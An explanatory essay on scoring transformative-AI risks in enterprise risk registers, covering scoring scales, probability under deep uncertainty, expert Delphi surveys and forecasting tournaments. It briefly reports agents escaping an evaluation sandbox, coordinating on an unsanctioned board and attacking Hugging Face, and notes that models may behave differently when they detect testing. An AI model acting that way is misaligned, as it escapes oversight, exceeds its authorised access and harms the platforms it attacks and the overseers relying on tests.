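# Converting unquantified unknowns about transformative AI into enterprise risk scores

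## What must a company know about a risk before it can score it?

In enterprise risk management (ERM), an organisation identifies, compares and responds to all the risks to its objectives together. It keeps a risk register, which lists each risk with a score, an owner and a response. The score is usually a likelihood rating multiplied by an impact rating. Managers use these scores to rank risks as different as a warehouse fire and a change in tax law.

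Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. It fits badly into a company's list of risks because specialists dispute how likely it is, its worst losses would extend beyond any one company, and there is little record to check estimates against. Much of what a company might want to record about it is an unquantified unknown, meaning a possible event or effect with no agreed probability or size of loss. How much this matters depends on what a score requires, which is easiest to see with an ordinary risk.

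Two frameworks supply most of the vocabulary of enterprise risk management (ERM). One comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five accounting, finance and audit associations fund. Its 2017 framework defines ERM as the "culture, capabilities, and practices" that an organisation builds into setting and carrying out its strategy. The other is ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, and the later AI-specific standards keep much of its language. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) adapted ISO 31000 and a US federal playbook into a six-step cycle in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8286r1). An organisation establishes the context, identifies its risks, analyses them, prioritises them, responds, and then monitors the results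 and adjusts. The guidance concerns cybersecurity, but the cycle is much the same for any risk.

### A supplier's data breach

A hypothetical retailer with 4,000 employees uses an outside firm to run its payroll. The firm holds every employee's bank details, and the retailer's risk manager wants to list this arrangement on the risk register.

A complete risk description covers the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that let it do harm, the resources it affects and the result. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a manager who is worried about floods, which is too vague to analyse. They would have the manager write that a hurricane could cause a storm surge, which could flood the data centre, damage critical servers and cost the business revenue. In the same way, the retailer replaces "Our payroll supplier might get hacked" with a full description: an attacker with a stolen password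 enters the payroll supplier's system and copies the bank details of current and former staff, and the retailer must notify them, pay for fraud monitoring and run payroll by hand for several weeks.

The next step is to rate the risk. The sample registers in the NIST report use decimals or the words low, medium and high, while many companies prefer a scale from 1 to 5. The retailer's scale might look like this.

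| Rating | Likelihood (chance within a year) | Impact (cost to the retailer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $500,000 to $2 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $2 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $10 million |

The risk manager first imagines the supplier with no particular protections, estimates a 30% chance of a breach each year and a cost of $3 million, and so rates both likelihood and impact at 4. Multiplying the two ratings gives 16, which falls in the red corner of the retailer's risk matrix. The matrix, which many companies call a heat map, is a grid of likelihood against impact whose cells give the risk level. The score of 16 is the inherent risk, the risk before counting any controls.

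But the supplier has controls. It requires a second login check, encrypts its files and must by contract report an intrusion within a day. The risk manager rates the risk again with these controls in mind, although people in the trade describe this as subtracting controls from the inherent risk. The chance falls to 10% and the cost to $1 million, so each scores 3 and the residual risk is 9. Inherent risk is slightly fictional, since it describes a company that has done nothing to protect itself. Quinn and colleagues mostly avoid it for that reason and speak of "current risk", which takes into account whatever the organisation has already done.

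Whether a score of 9 is acceptable depends on the retailer's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to seek, and its risk tolerance, the limit it will not exceed for a given risk. The NIST report uses email as an example. The appetite statement might be that email should be available for the large majority of the day, while the matching tolerance statement would be that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes. If the retailer's board tolerates a score of no more than 8 for any single supplier, the payroll risk is over the limit. The company has four standard responses: accept the risk, transfer part of it (by buying insurance, for example), mitigate it or avoid it. The risk manager finds that the supplier still holds records on thousands of people who left years ago. Deleting those records would cut the likely cost to $400,000, lowering the impact to 2 and the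 score to 6, which is within the limit.

The head of procurement becomes the risk's owner and answers for it if it drifts. The owner also watches a key risk indicator, a measurement that signals whether the risk is rising or falling, such as the number of overdue security fixes at the supplier. Once a quarter, the board sees a line with the risk's score, owner and trend.

### What the procedure takes for granted

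The retailer could score this risk easily because it already knew a good deal about it. It had defined the event clearly enough that two people could agree afterwards whether it had happened. It also had a time horizon, since the 10% is a chance per year. If that chance stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the probability of at least one breach in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On the retailer's scale, using ten years instead of one moves likelihood from 3 to 5 and, with impact still at 3, the score from 9 to 15, even though the risk itself has not changed. This is why Quinn and colleagues ask every unit in an enterprise to use the same time frame.

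The procedure also needs a probability. For a data breach, an analyst can estimate one from the supplier's own incidents, what happened to similar firms and the state of the systems. The NIST report lists several techniques for doing this, including Bayesian analysis, which revises a probability as evidence arrives, and Monte Carlo simulation, which samples repeatedly from uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of results. All of these techniques work better when breaches have happened before.

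The company must also express the loss in units that other risks share. Quinn and colleagues observe that a staff retention problem is hard to compare with a disaster recovery problem, so companies often convert both into money. Quinn and colleagues also want the total to include secondary losses, such as customers who leave in frustration or penalties for missing a contractual service level. Damage to reputation is harder to price, and their report lists it in a separate column of the enterprise register.

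Lastly, the retailer assumed it could estimate the effect of its controls. It claimed a login check, encryption and a contract clause cut the chance of a breach from 30% to 10%. An assessor can at least test whether the login check works and whether the files are encrypted, and experience with other suppliers gives some idea of how much such controls help.

With all five, the retailer could skip the ratings and calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Before controls, that is 30% of $3 million, or $900,000 a year. After controls, it is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000 a year. The expected loss fell by almost nine tenths while the score fell only from 16 to 9, so the score is at best a way to rank risks and a poor measure of their size.

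### From the technical register to the board

In a large enterprise, the payroll entry would begin in a register several levels below the board. Quinn and colleagues describe registers for the single computer system, the organisation (a subsidiary or department) and the enterprise. At each level, risk officers group similar risks, convert the ratings to a common meaning, decide which risks matter at that level and pass the most important upward. The conversion is necessary because one business unit may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "moderate" under the same conditions. At the top, the finance chief and other senior executives work out what the combined risks mean for cash, capital and the mission. A shortlist from the enterprise register, called the enterprise risk profile, then goes to the decision-makers.

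A good deal of detail is lost between the cybersecurity register and the enterprise register. In the report's sample cybersecurity register, a lost workstation containing digital designs has a likelihood of 0.8 and an impact of 0.7, which gives an exposure of 56%, or moderate. This figure is a probability multiplied by a position on an impact scale, so it is not itself a probability. The sample enterprise register uses words instead of decimals. In it, a security event at a third-party partner has low financial impact, high impact on reputation and on the mission, and moderate likelihood and exposure. The risk's owner is in procurement, and the responses include stricter contract clauses and an assessment of the most important suppliers.

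That entry ranks third of ten. Even in this official model register, the score is only one input to the ranking. A fall in sales from tariffs has low exposure but ranks seventh, one place above a squeeze on customers' budgets, which has moderate exposure. Quinn and colleagues do not explain this pair, but they say that senior officials may add their own judgement of likelihood and impact, and that context or stakeholders' priorities may change the order.

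Some risks arise only when others occur together. If one entry covers a website outage and another covers an outage of the customer help desk, Quinn and colleagues suggest that the company may need a third for both at once. A roll-up that only collects entries from lower levels of the company will miss this combined risk unless someone looks for it.

### The quarrel over scoring

Many professionals are not content with all this, even for suppliers and floods, and some of the sharpest criticism appears in COSO's own guidance. On May 4, 2026, COSO (2026) announced a paper meant to move ERM "from documentation to action". *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026) draws on interviews with senior leaders and on a survey that COSO and the consultancy Crowe ran in January 2026. In the survey, 98% of respondents believed that ERM should play a more strategic role in their organisations,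 but only 7% of programmes were fully integrated into decisions about strategy.

The paper also reports that people most commonly perceive 54% of ERM programmes as a compliance or assurance function, and 28% as a strategic partner. These figures measure the programmes' reputation, as reported by risk professionals, and do not directly measure whether the programmes reduce losses. Lamb (2026), in *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance*, also interprets the 54% as more than half of respondents describing how others view their programme. Luttenton and colleagues do not give the number of respondents, so readers cannot judge the margin of error. Since the respondents were risk leaders and practitioners, it is unsurprising that nearly all of them wanted their own function to matter more.

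A survey with a published sample points in the same direction. According to AICPA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026), 30% of 331 senior executives and board-level leaders described their risk oversight as mature or robust, and 29% had formally set out their risk appetite in the context of strategic planning. Only 11% thought that their risk process gave them a distinctive strategic or competitive advantage. (AICPA, the American Institute of CPAs, is one of COSO's five sponsors, so the two surveys come from neighbouring circles.)

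Luttenton and colleagues criticize what they call "scoring theater". Part of their complaint is that no executive wants to own a high score, so a meeting that should be about what could upset the plan becomes a negotiation over likelihood and impact. The negotiation continues until the risk moves out of the upper-right corner of the heat map, even though the company's exposure hasn't changed. This is plausible, given that only 20% of their respondents reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions.

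They also argue that multiplying likelihood by impact approximates an average loss, whereas boards often need to know about unusual losses and how quickly conditions could change. In the retailer's figures, a 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 million have the same expected loss of $100,000, but a firm with $5 million in the bank would survive only the $1 million loss without help.

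They propose a modest alternative, in which an organisation takes one decision that matters, describes a base case and a disruption case, gives a range for the outcomes and names two triggers. A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, after which the organisation must act or reassess. For the payroll supplier, the disruption case might be a month in which wages go out late, and the triggers might be a failed security audit and a reported break-in at another of the supplier's clients. They accept that leaders still need to know which risks matter most, and would compare risks by the range of outcomes, how quickly things could change and the threat to strategic objectives.

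The case for this relies on interviews and examples and doesn't compare companies that dropped scores with companies that kept them. The three writers also work in Crowe's consulting business, which advises on ERM. One of their own success stories gives some support to measurement, since it describes a chief risk officer at a brokerage who won credibility by carefully recording loss events and reducing the losses.

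Quinn and colleagues are also uneasy about informal scoring, and prefer quantitative methods where the data allow. They encourage companies to express risk in money, and show a curve for an imaginary organisation with roughly a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. Luttenton and colleagues, by contrast, advise against trying to quantify everything and warn of false precision. A company with good loss data could follow both, but the disagreement matters for transformative AI, where data are very scarce.

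### Four ways of not knowing

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI risks by whether assessors are aware of a risk and whether they understand it, which gives four combinations.

| Combination | State of knowledge | AI example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Aware of the risk, and understand it | A system exploits its reward function (the signal that training teaches it to maximise) in an unintended but predictable way, and testers can reproduce it | Measurement and quantification |
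| Unknown known | Understand the mechanism, but have not noticed the risk | Theory covers certain edge cases, but the existing tests miss them | Monitoring in use, rigorous testing, review of assumptions |
| Known unknown | Aware of the risk, but do not understand it | Past trends suggest a sudden jump in ability, but its form and consequences remain unclear | Scenario modelling, simulation, forward-looking threat modelling |
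| Unknown unknown | Neither aware of the risk nor understand it | An unprecedented combination of factors produces a failure that no data foreshadowed | Adaptive threat modelling, exploration of failure modes, repeated assessment |

(The last example is a bit of a cheat, since a risk that someone can describe in any detail is no longer an unknown unknown.)

A known known can go through the retailer's procedure mostly unchanged. An unknown known requires a better search, but once somebody finds it, the company can use the same procedure. The company can describe a known unknown, perhaps well, but has no solid basis for estimating its likelihood. It cannot even describe an unknown unknown, so there is no register entry to score. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the overall assessment for such risks.

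Wisakanto and colleagues made this table for general-purpose AI systems, but transformative AI also includes what happens to wages, prices, competitors and governments when such systems spread. They expect the hardest cases to be among these wider effects. They argue that technical faults tend to be measurable, while effects on society include some risks that nobody currently recognises or understands. A company that tries to score transformative AI will therefore find that much of its material consists of known unknowns, and it won't know how many other risks it has missed.

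### Who is doing the scoring

Where a risk falls in the table also depends on who is assessing it. A weakness that a developer has found in testing may be an unknown unknown to its customers. Companies relate to transformative AI in three ways, and each leaves a different part of the scoring procedure blank.

A company that develops frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, has the most information. It can test a model before release, add safeguards, restrict access or delay the launch, so it has some influence over both likelihood and impact. It still lacks a record of how often a given test result leads to real-world harm. The impact column of its risk register also presents an unusual problem, because much of the harm might fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

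A company that uses AI is closer to the retailer with the payroll supplier. An insurer that lets an AI agent settle small claims can define an event (the agent pays thousands of claims it should have refused), count errors, cap the size of payments and require a person to approve anything unusual. It depends on the developer for the inner workings of the model and for changes in the next version. The ordinary cycle works fairly well for faults in the insurer's own use of the system, but much less well for the risk that the same technology halves the price of insurance.

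Some companies are exposed only to the effects of transformative AI. A landlord that rents offices to accountants and call centres, for example, may neither build nor use AI, but its tenants may need only half as many desks in a few years. The landlord has no contract with a developer, no test results and no way to make the event less likely, so nothing it does changes its likelihood rating. Its controls, such as lower debt, shorter commitments or buildings it can convert to other uses, can only reduce the impact. Any difference between its inherent and residual risk must therefore come from the impact rating.

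One company can be all three at once. A frontier developer also uses its own models and is exposed to those of its competitors. It would do better to write three entries in its risk register than one called "AI risk", because the events, owners and controls all differ. The time horizons also differ. An insurer can review its claims agent every quarter, but a landlord deciding on a ten-year lease needs a view of the next ten years. Few companies have a routine for forming one. In the AICPA survey, only 22% said their risk process explicitly engages leaders in thinking about risks five to ten years out.

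## Can a probability be given to something that has never happened?

The landlord with the ten-year leases has to fill in a likelihood column. The retailer could count past breaches at payroll suppliers, but the landlord has no past cases to count because AI has never emptied the offices of a whole city. The landlord could still write 10%, but economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued for a century about what such a figure would mean.

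### Risk, uncertainty and bets

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances that can be measured, either by reasoning about something symmetrical, like a die, or by counting many similar cases. In one of his examples, some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but a producer who knows roughly what share will burst can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. By his standard, the landlord's 10% is an opinion, even though it looks like a measurement.

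Subjective Bayesians can give a probability to something that has never happened because they treat probability as a degree of belief, an approach that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. They would measure the landlord's belief with a ticket that pays $100 if AI has emptied half of the landlord's offices ten years from now. At some price, the landlord would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is $10, the landlord's probability is 10%, even if the landlord protests that nobody could know. The prices also have to be consistent. Someone who would pay $60 for this ticket and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the offices stay full has spent $120 to collect $100, whatever happens. Only prices that obey the rules of probability prevent such guaranteed losses.

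Companies often bet on whether something that has never happened will happen. A firm that refuses to spend $1 million to remove a possible loss of $50 million is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 2%. The refusal sets only an upper limit. If the same firm would have paid $200,000 for the same protection, its probability lies between 0.4% and 2%, and it may have no more exact opinion than that.

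Daniel Ellsberg described a well-known difficulty for the Bayesian view in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits this preference, because it would have to be below one half when they bet on red and above one half when they bet on black. A strict Bayesian considers this preference a mistake, while others think it is a sensible response to knowing so little about the second urn.

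Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), wrote about deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They had a practical worry about single numbers. A board that hears only "10%" cannot tell whether all its advisers estimate 10%, or whether half think the event is practically impossible and the other half put it at 20% because they disagree about how the world works. In the second case, the board might do better to pay for research into which half is right. A Bayesian can answer that the board should give each theory a weight and take the average, but the advisers disagree about those weights.

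Anyone willing to bet on an event can give it a probability, even if it has never happened. How much a company should rely on that probability depends on what produced it, which a single figure doesn't show.

### A range instead of a number

An interval probability gives a lowest and a highest figure. The statistician Peter Walley set out an influential version in 1991, which uses the same betting ticket but doesn't assume that it has one fair price. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. The two nearly meet when the data are good, and the gap widens as the data get poorer. At prices within the gap, the person declines to trade.

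Suppose the landlord stands to lose $10 million and puts the chance at between 1% and 20%. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $2 million. Shorter commitments would halve the loss, which makes them worth between $50,000 and $1 million. If they cost $30,000, the landlord should agree to them at any probability in the range, and if they cost $2 million, the landlord should refuse. If they cost $400,000, they pay off only when the probability is above 8%. The landlord's advisers can then argue about whether the probability is above 8%, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

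Critics of intervals point out that the endpoints need a basis too. A very cautious analyst could give a range of 0% to 100%, which is honest but doesn't help the company decide what to do. The company also needs a rule for cases where the two ends of the range support different decisions, and it could reasonably choose to be cautious or to use the midpoint. Most risk registers have only one cell for likelihood, so somebody will end up picking a number from the range.

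### Why AI is harder than a pandemic

A rare event can still have a usable record. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that a natural pandemic would kill over a million people within ten years. They counted four such pandemics in the past century, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − 4/100)¹⁰, or 33.5%. Their own forecasts ranged from 10% to 30% and combined to 22%. The Spanish flu ended just before their hundred years began, and extending the period to include it raises the historical figure to about 38%. The choice of period changes the estimate, but 22%, 33.5% and 38% all fall in the same band of the retailer's likelihood scale.

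People disagree about which historical record to use for AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. It has asked them how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The choice of precedent affects how serious the risk looks to a company, because electricity brought a century of growth along with some fatal accidents, while the rise of humans harmed many other species.

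AI systems also change faster than people can assess them. The same survey asked about a benchmark from METR, an independent evaluator, that measures the length of software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the previous record.

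Tests of the models themselves have another weakness. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model misbehaves in none of them. By the usual statistical rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, assuming that the tests resemble real use. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently elsewhere. The 0.3% would then describe only its behaviour in tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

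Finally, many AI risks can share one cause, which is seldom true of risks such as a warehouse fire and a change in tax law. Thousands of products may run on the same AI model, so a single flaw or jump in ability in that model could raise dozens of scores in a risk register on the same day.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

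Before that summer, a risk manager who wrote "agents escape from a test and cooperate in an attack" was describing a hypothetical scenario. The entry now has a documented case behind it. In Wisakanto and colleagues' terms, part of a known unknown is becoming a known known. An insurer with its own claims agent has good reason to raise its estimate for unauthorised actions.

It's much harder to turn the incidents into a rate. The Hugging Face attack could count as one event or as 700. The 19 cases are those that one company found and chose to publish, and a developer with a short list may have searched less thoroughly. An analyst would also need to know how many agents were running, for how long, and with what access. Developers change their safeguards after an incident and then release more capable models, so a rate from last summer may not apply next summer.

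Even a perfect rate for break-ins would not give a rate for catastrophes, because specialists disagree about how often a small failure grows into a large one. Counting AI catastrophes directly does not help either, because there have been none and the estimate then depends on when the count starts. A rule from Laplace puts the chance of an event in the coming year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. The chance is about 17% if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 (n = 4), but 1.4% if it starts with the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name (n = 70).

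### The 2026 Delphi study

The alternative to counting is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before revising their own. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the data or the analysis.

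The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all three. The 24 risks on the list ranged from toxic content and fraud to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

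For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the harm it would cause in the five years to September 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
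| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept both descriptions short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

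Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The five risks below had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
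| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" refers to the risk that AI systems acquire abilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-proliferation, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. The severity scores are so close that their order means little. With pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The experts judged the information, finance and national security sectors the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments.

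The researchers produced the interval from 16.9% to 26.4% by resampling their experts many times and recording how far the average moved. It shows how much the average depends on which experts took part. Individual experts' estimates may fall far outside it, and so may the truth. It is therefore not an interval probability, which is meant to show how little somebody knows.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and cite US guidelines for dam safety. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point. But a dam engineer can draw on flood records and experience with other dams. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their own figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move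 a risk across the 10% line. The figures are good evidence that many specialists are worried, but weaker evidence about whether a dam-safety threshold applies.

The form of the question may also have pushed the numbers up. People who divide points among boxes tend to put something in every box, and someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts clearly did more than this, since an even spread would give an average severity of 3.0. But the habit of putting something in every box might explain why the experts gave even toxic content a 5% chance of catastrophe under mitigations. One expert wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely, but kept "a small tail risk" for it.

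Adding the 18 risks together would also be a mistake. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely, but if all 18 described the same disaster, the chance would stay at 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated but did not ask about their joint probability. They note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A company that copies both risks into its register may count one disaster twice.

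### How bad is a catastrophe?

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) said the study gave a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Somebody may well repeat that to a board, but the study also counted an outcome as catastrophic if it cost over $100 billion and killed nobody, or if it did comparable damage to privacy or democracy. The published 21.5% does not show how much of the chance comes from each kind of harm.

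Treating a million deaths as equivalent to a $100 billion loss puts the value of each life at $100,000, while US regulators commonly use a figure above $10 million. At the regulators' figure, a million deaths would be a loss of more than $10 trillion, which is more than 100 times the $100 billion threshold.

Other surveys use different thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's major harm event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which implies $2 billion per death. One of the thresholds in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which implies $2.2 million per death. These differences reflect the difficulty of setting thresholds, not views on the value of life. But a risk manager who compares the probabilities without reading the definitions will compare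 different events.

The financial threshold for a catastrophe may also be easier to reach than it looks. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. Interpolating linearly for the missing years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, fraud reported in one country could pass the catastrophic threshold without any single dramatic event.

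Whether it should pass depends on whether five years of small losses add up to one large harm, and on what those losses are compared with. One of the Delphi experts asked whether "harm" meant all the harm AI does or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The expert gave the example of a medical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test their insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths to blame on the formula.

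Small details of wording can decide whether an event counts. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

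### Two ways to average

Suppose that two experts use the Delphi scale for the same risk.

| | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Expert B | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If a risk manager asks two experts for their best guess and both answer "substantial", the average is also "substantial", and the risk register shows no chance of catastrophe. If the risk manager averages the experts' probability distributions instead, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Both calculations are correct, but the first keeps only each expert's most likely outcome. For a risk with rare and enormous losses, most of the expected loss may come from the outcomes it leaves out.

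A best guess leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the average of their distributions hides how much the experts disagree, because two people who each said 20% would have produced the same figure. Something close to this seems to have happened in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, where the experts' median scores clustered around "substantial" even though the experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe.

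The choice of average also matters when opinions are far apart. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report means and LEAP mostly reports medians, so some of the difference between their results may come from the type of average used.

### How far apart the forecasters are

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether argument could bring people's views closer together. It ran from June to October with 169 specialists and superforecasters, and rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Few changed their minds, and at the end the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

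A follow-up exercise brought together people from the two extremes. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds, but neither side moved much. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point. The simple average of the two groups is about 10% and the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 1.5%, but it's doubtful whether either figure describes anyone's opinion.

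The questions put to the newer panels cover somewhat different events. The four AI models in this table are leading language models that the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts in September 2026.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts (mean) | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% by 2030 |
| LEAP experts (median) | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
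| LEAP superforecasters (median) | The same | 70% by 2050 |
| LEAP's general public | The same | 35% by 2050 |
| LEAP experts (median) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four AI models (median) | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

Different definitions of the event explain much of the gap between 62% and 2%, since 10% of humanity is over 800 million people, but they don't explain all of it. LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave nearly the same chance to a catastrophe from just one of their 24 risks, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher. However, the Delphi question also counted damage to democracy and other intangible harms, and did not require a single identifiable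 event. The respondents differed too. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most, and each specialist rated only the areas they worked in.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that matches people at most kinds of work, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring as limitations of expert surveys in general. A question from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is an example of framing. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and LEAP's first report treated the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" is predicting how the vote will split, which is different from giving rapid progress a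 30% chance. The institute has since corrected the text of *Introducing LEAP*.

Experts and superforecasters show some sign of converging on how much AI will matter. Among panellists who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' expected level on the technology scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. Nine months of AI progress may have done more to narrow it than the tournament's months of debate.

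### How their forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technological change in general.

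The newer panels have made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of LEAP, compares its forecasts with events. He says he was more bullish than most when he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

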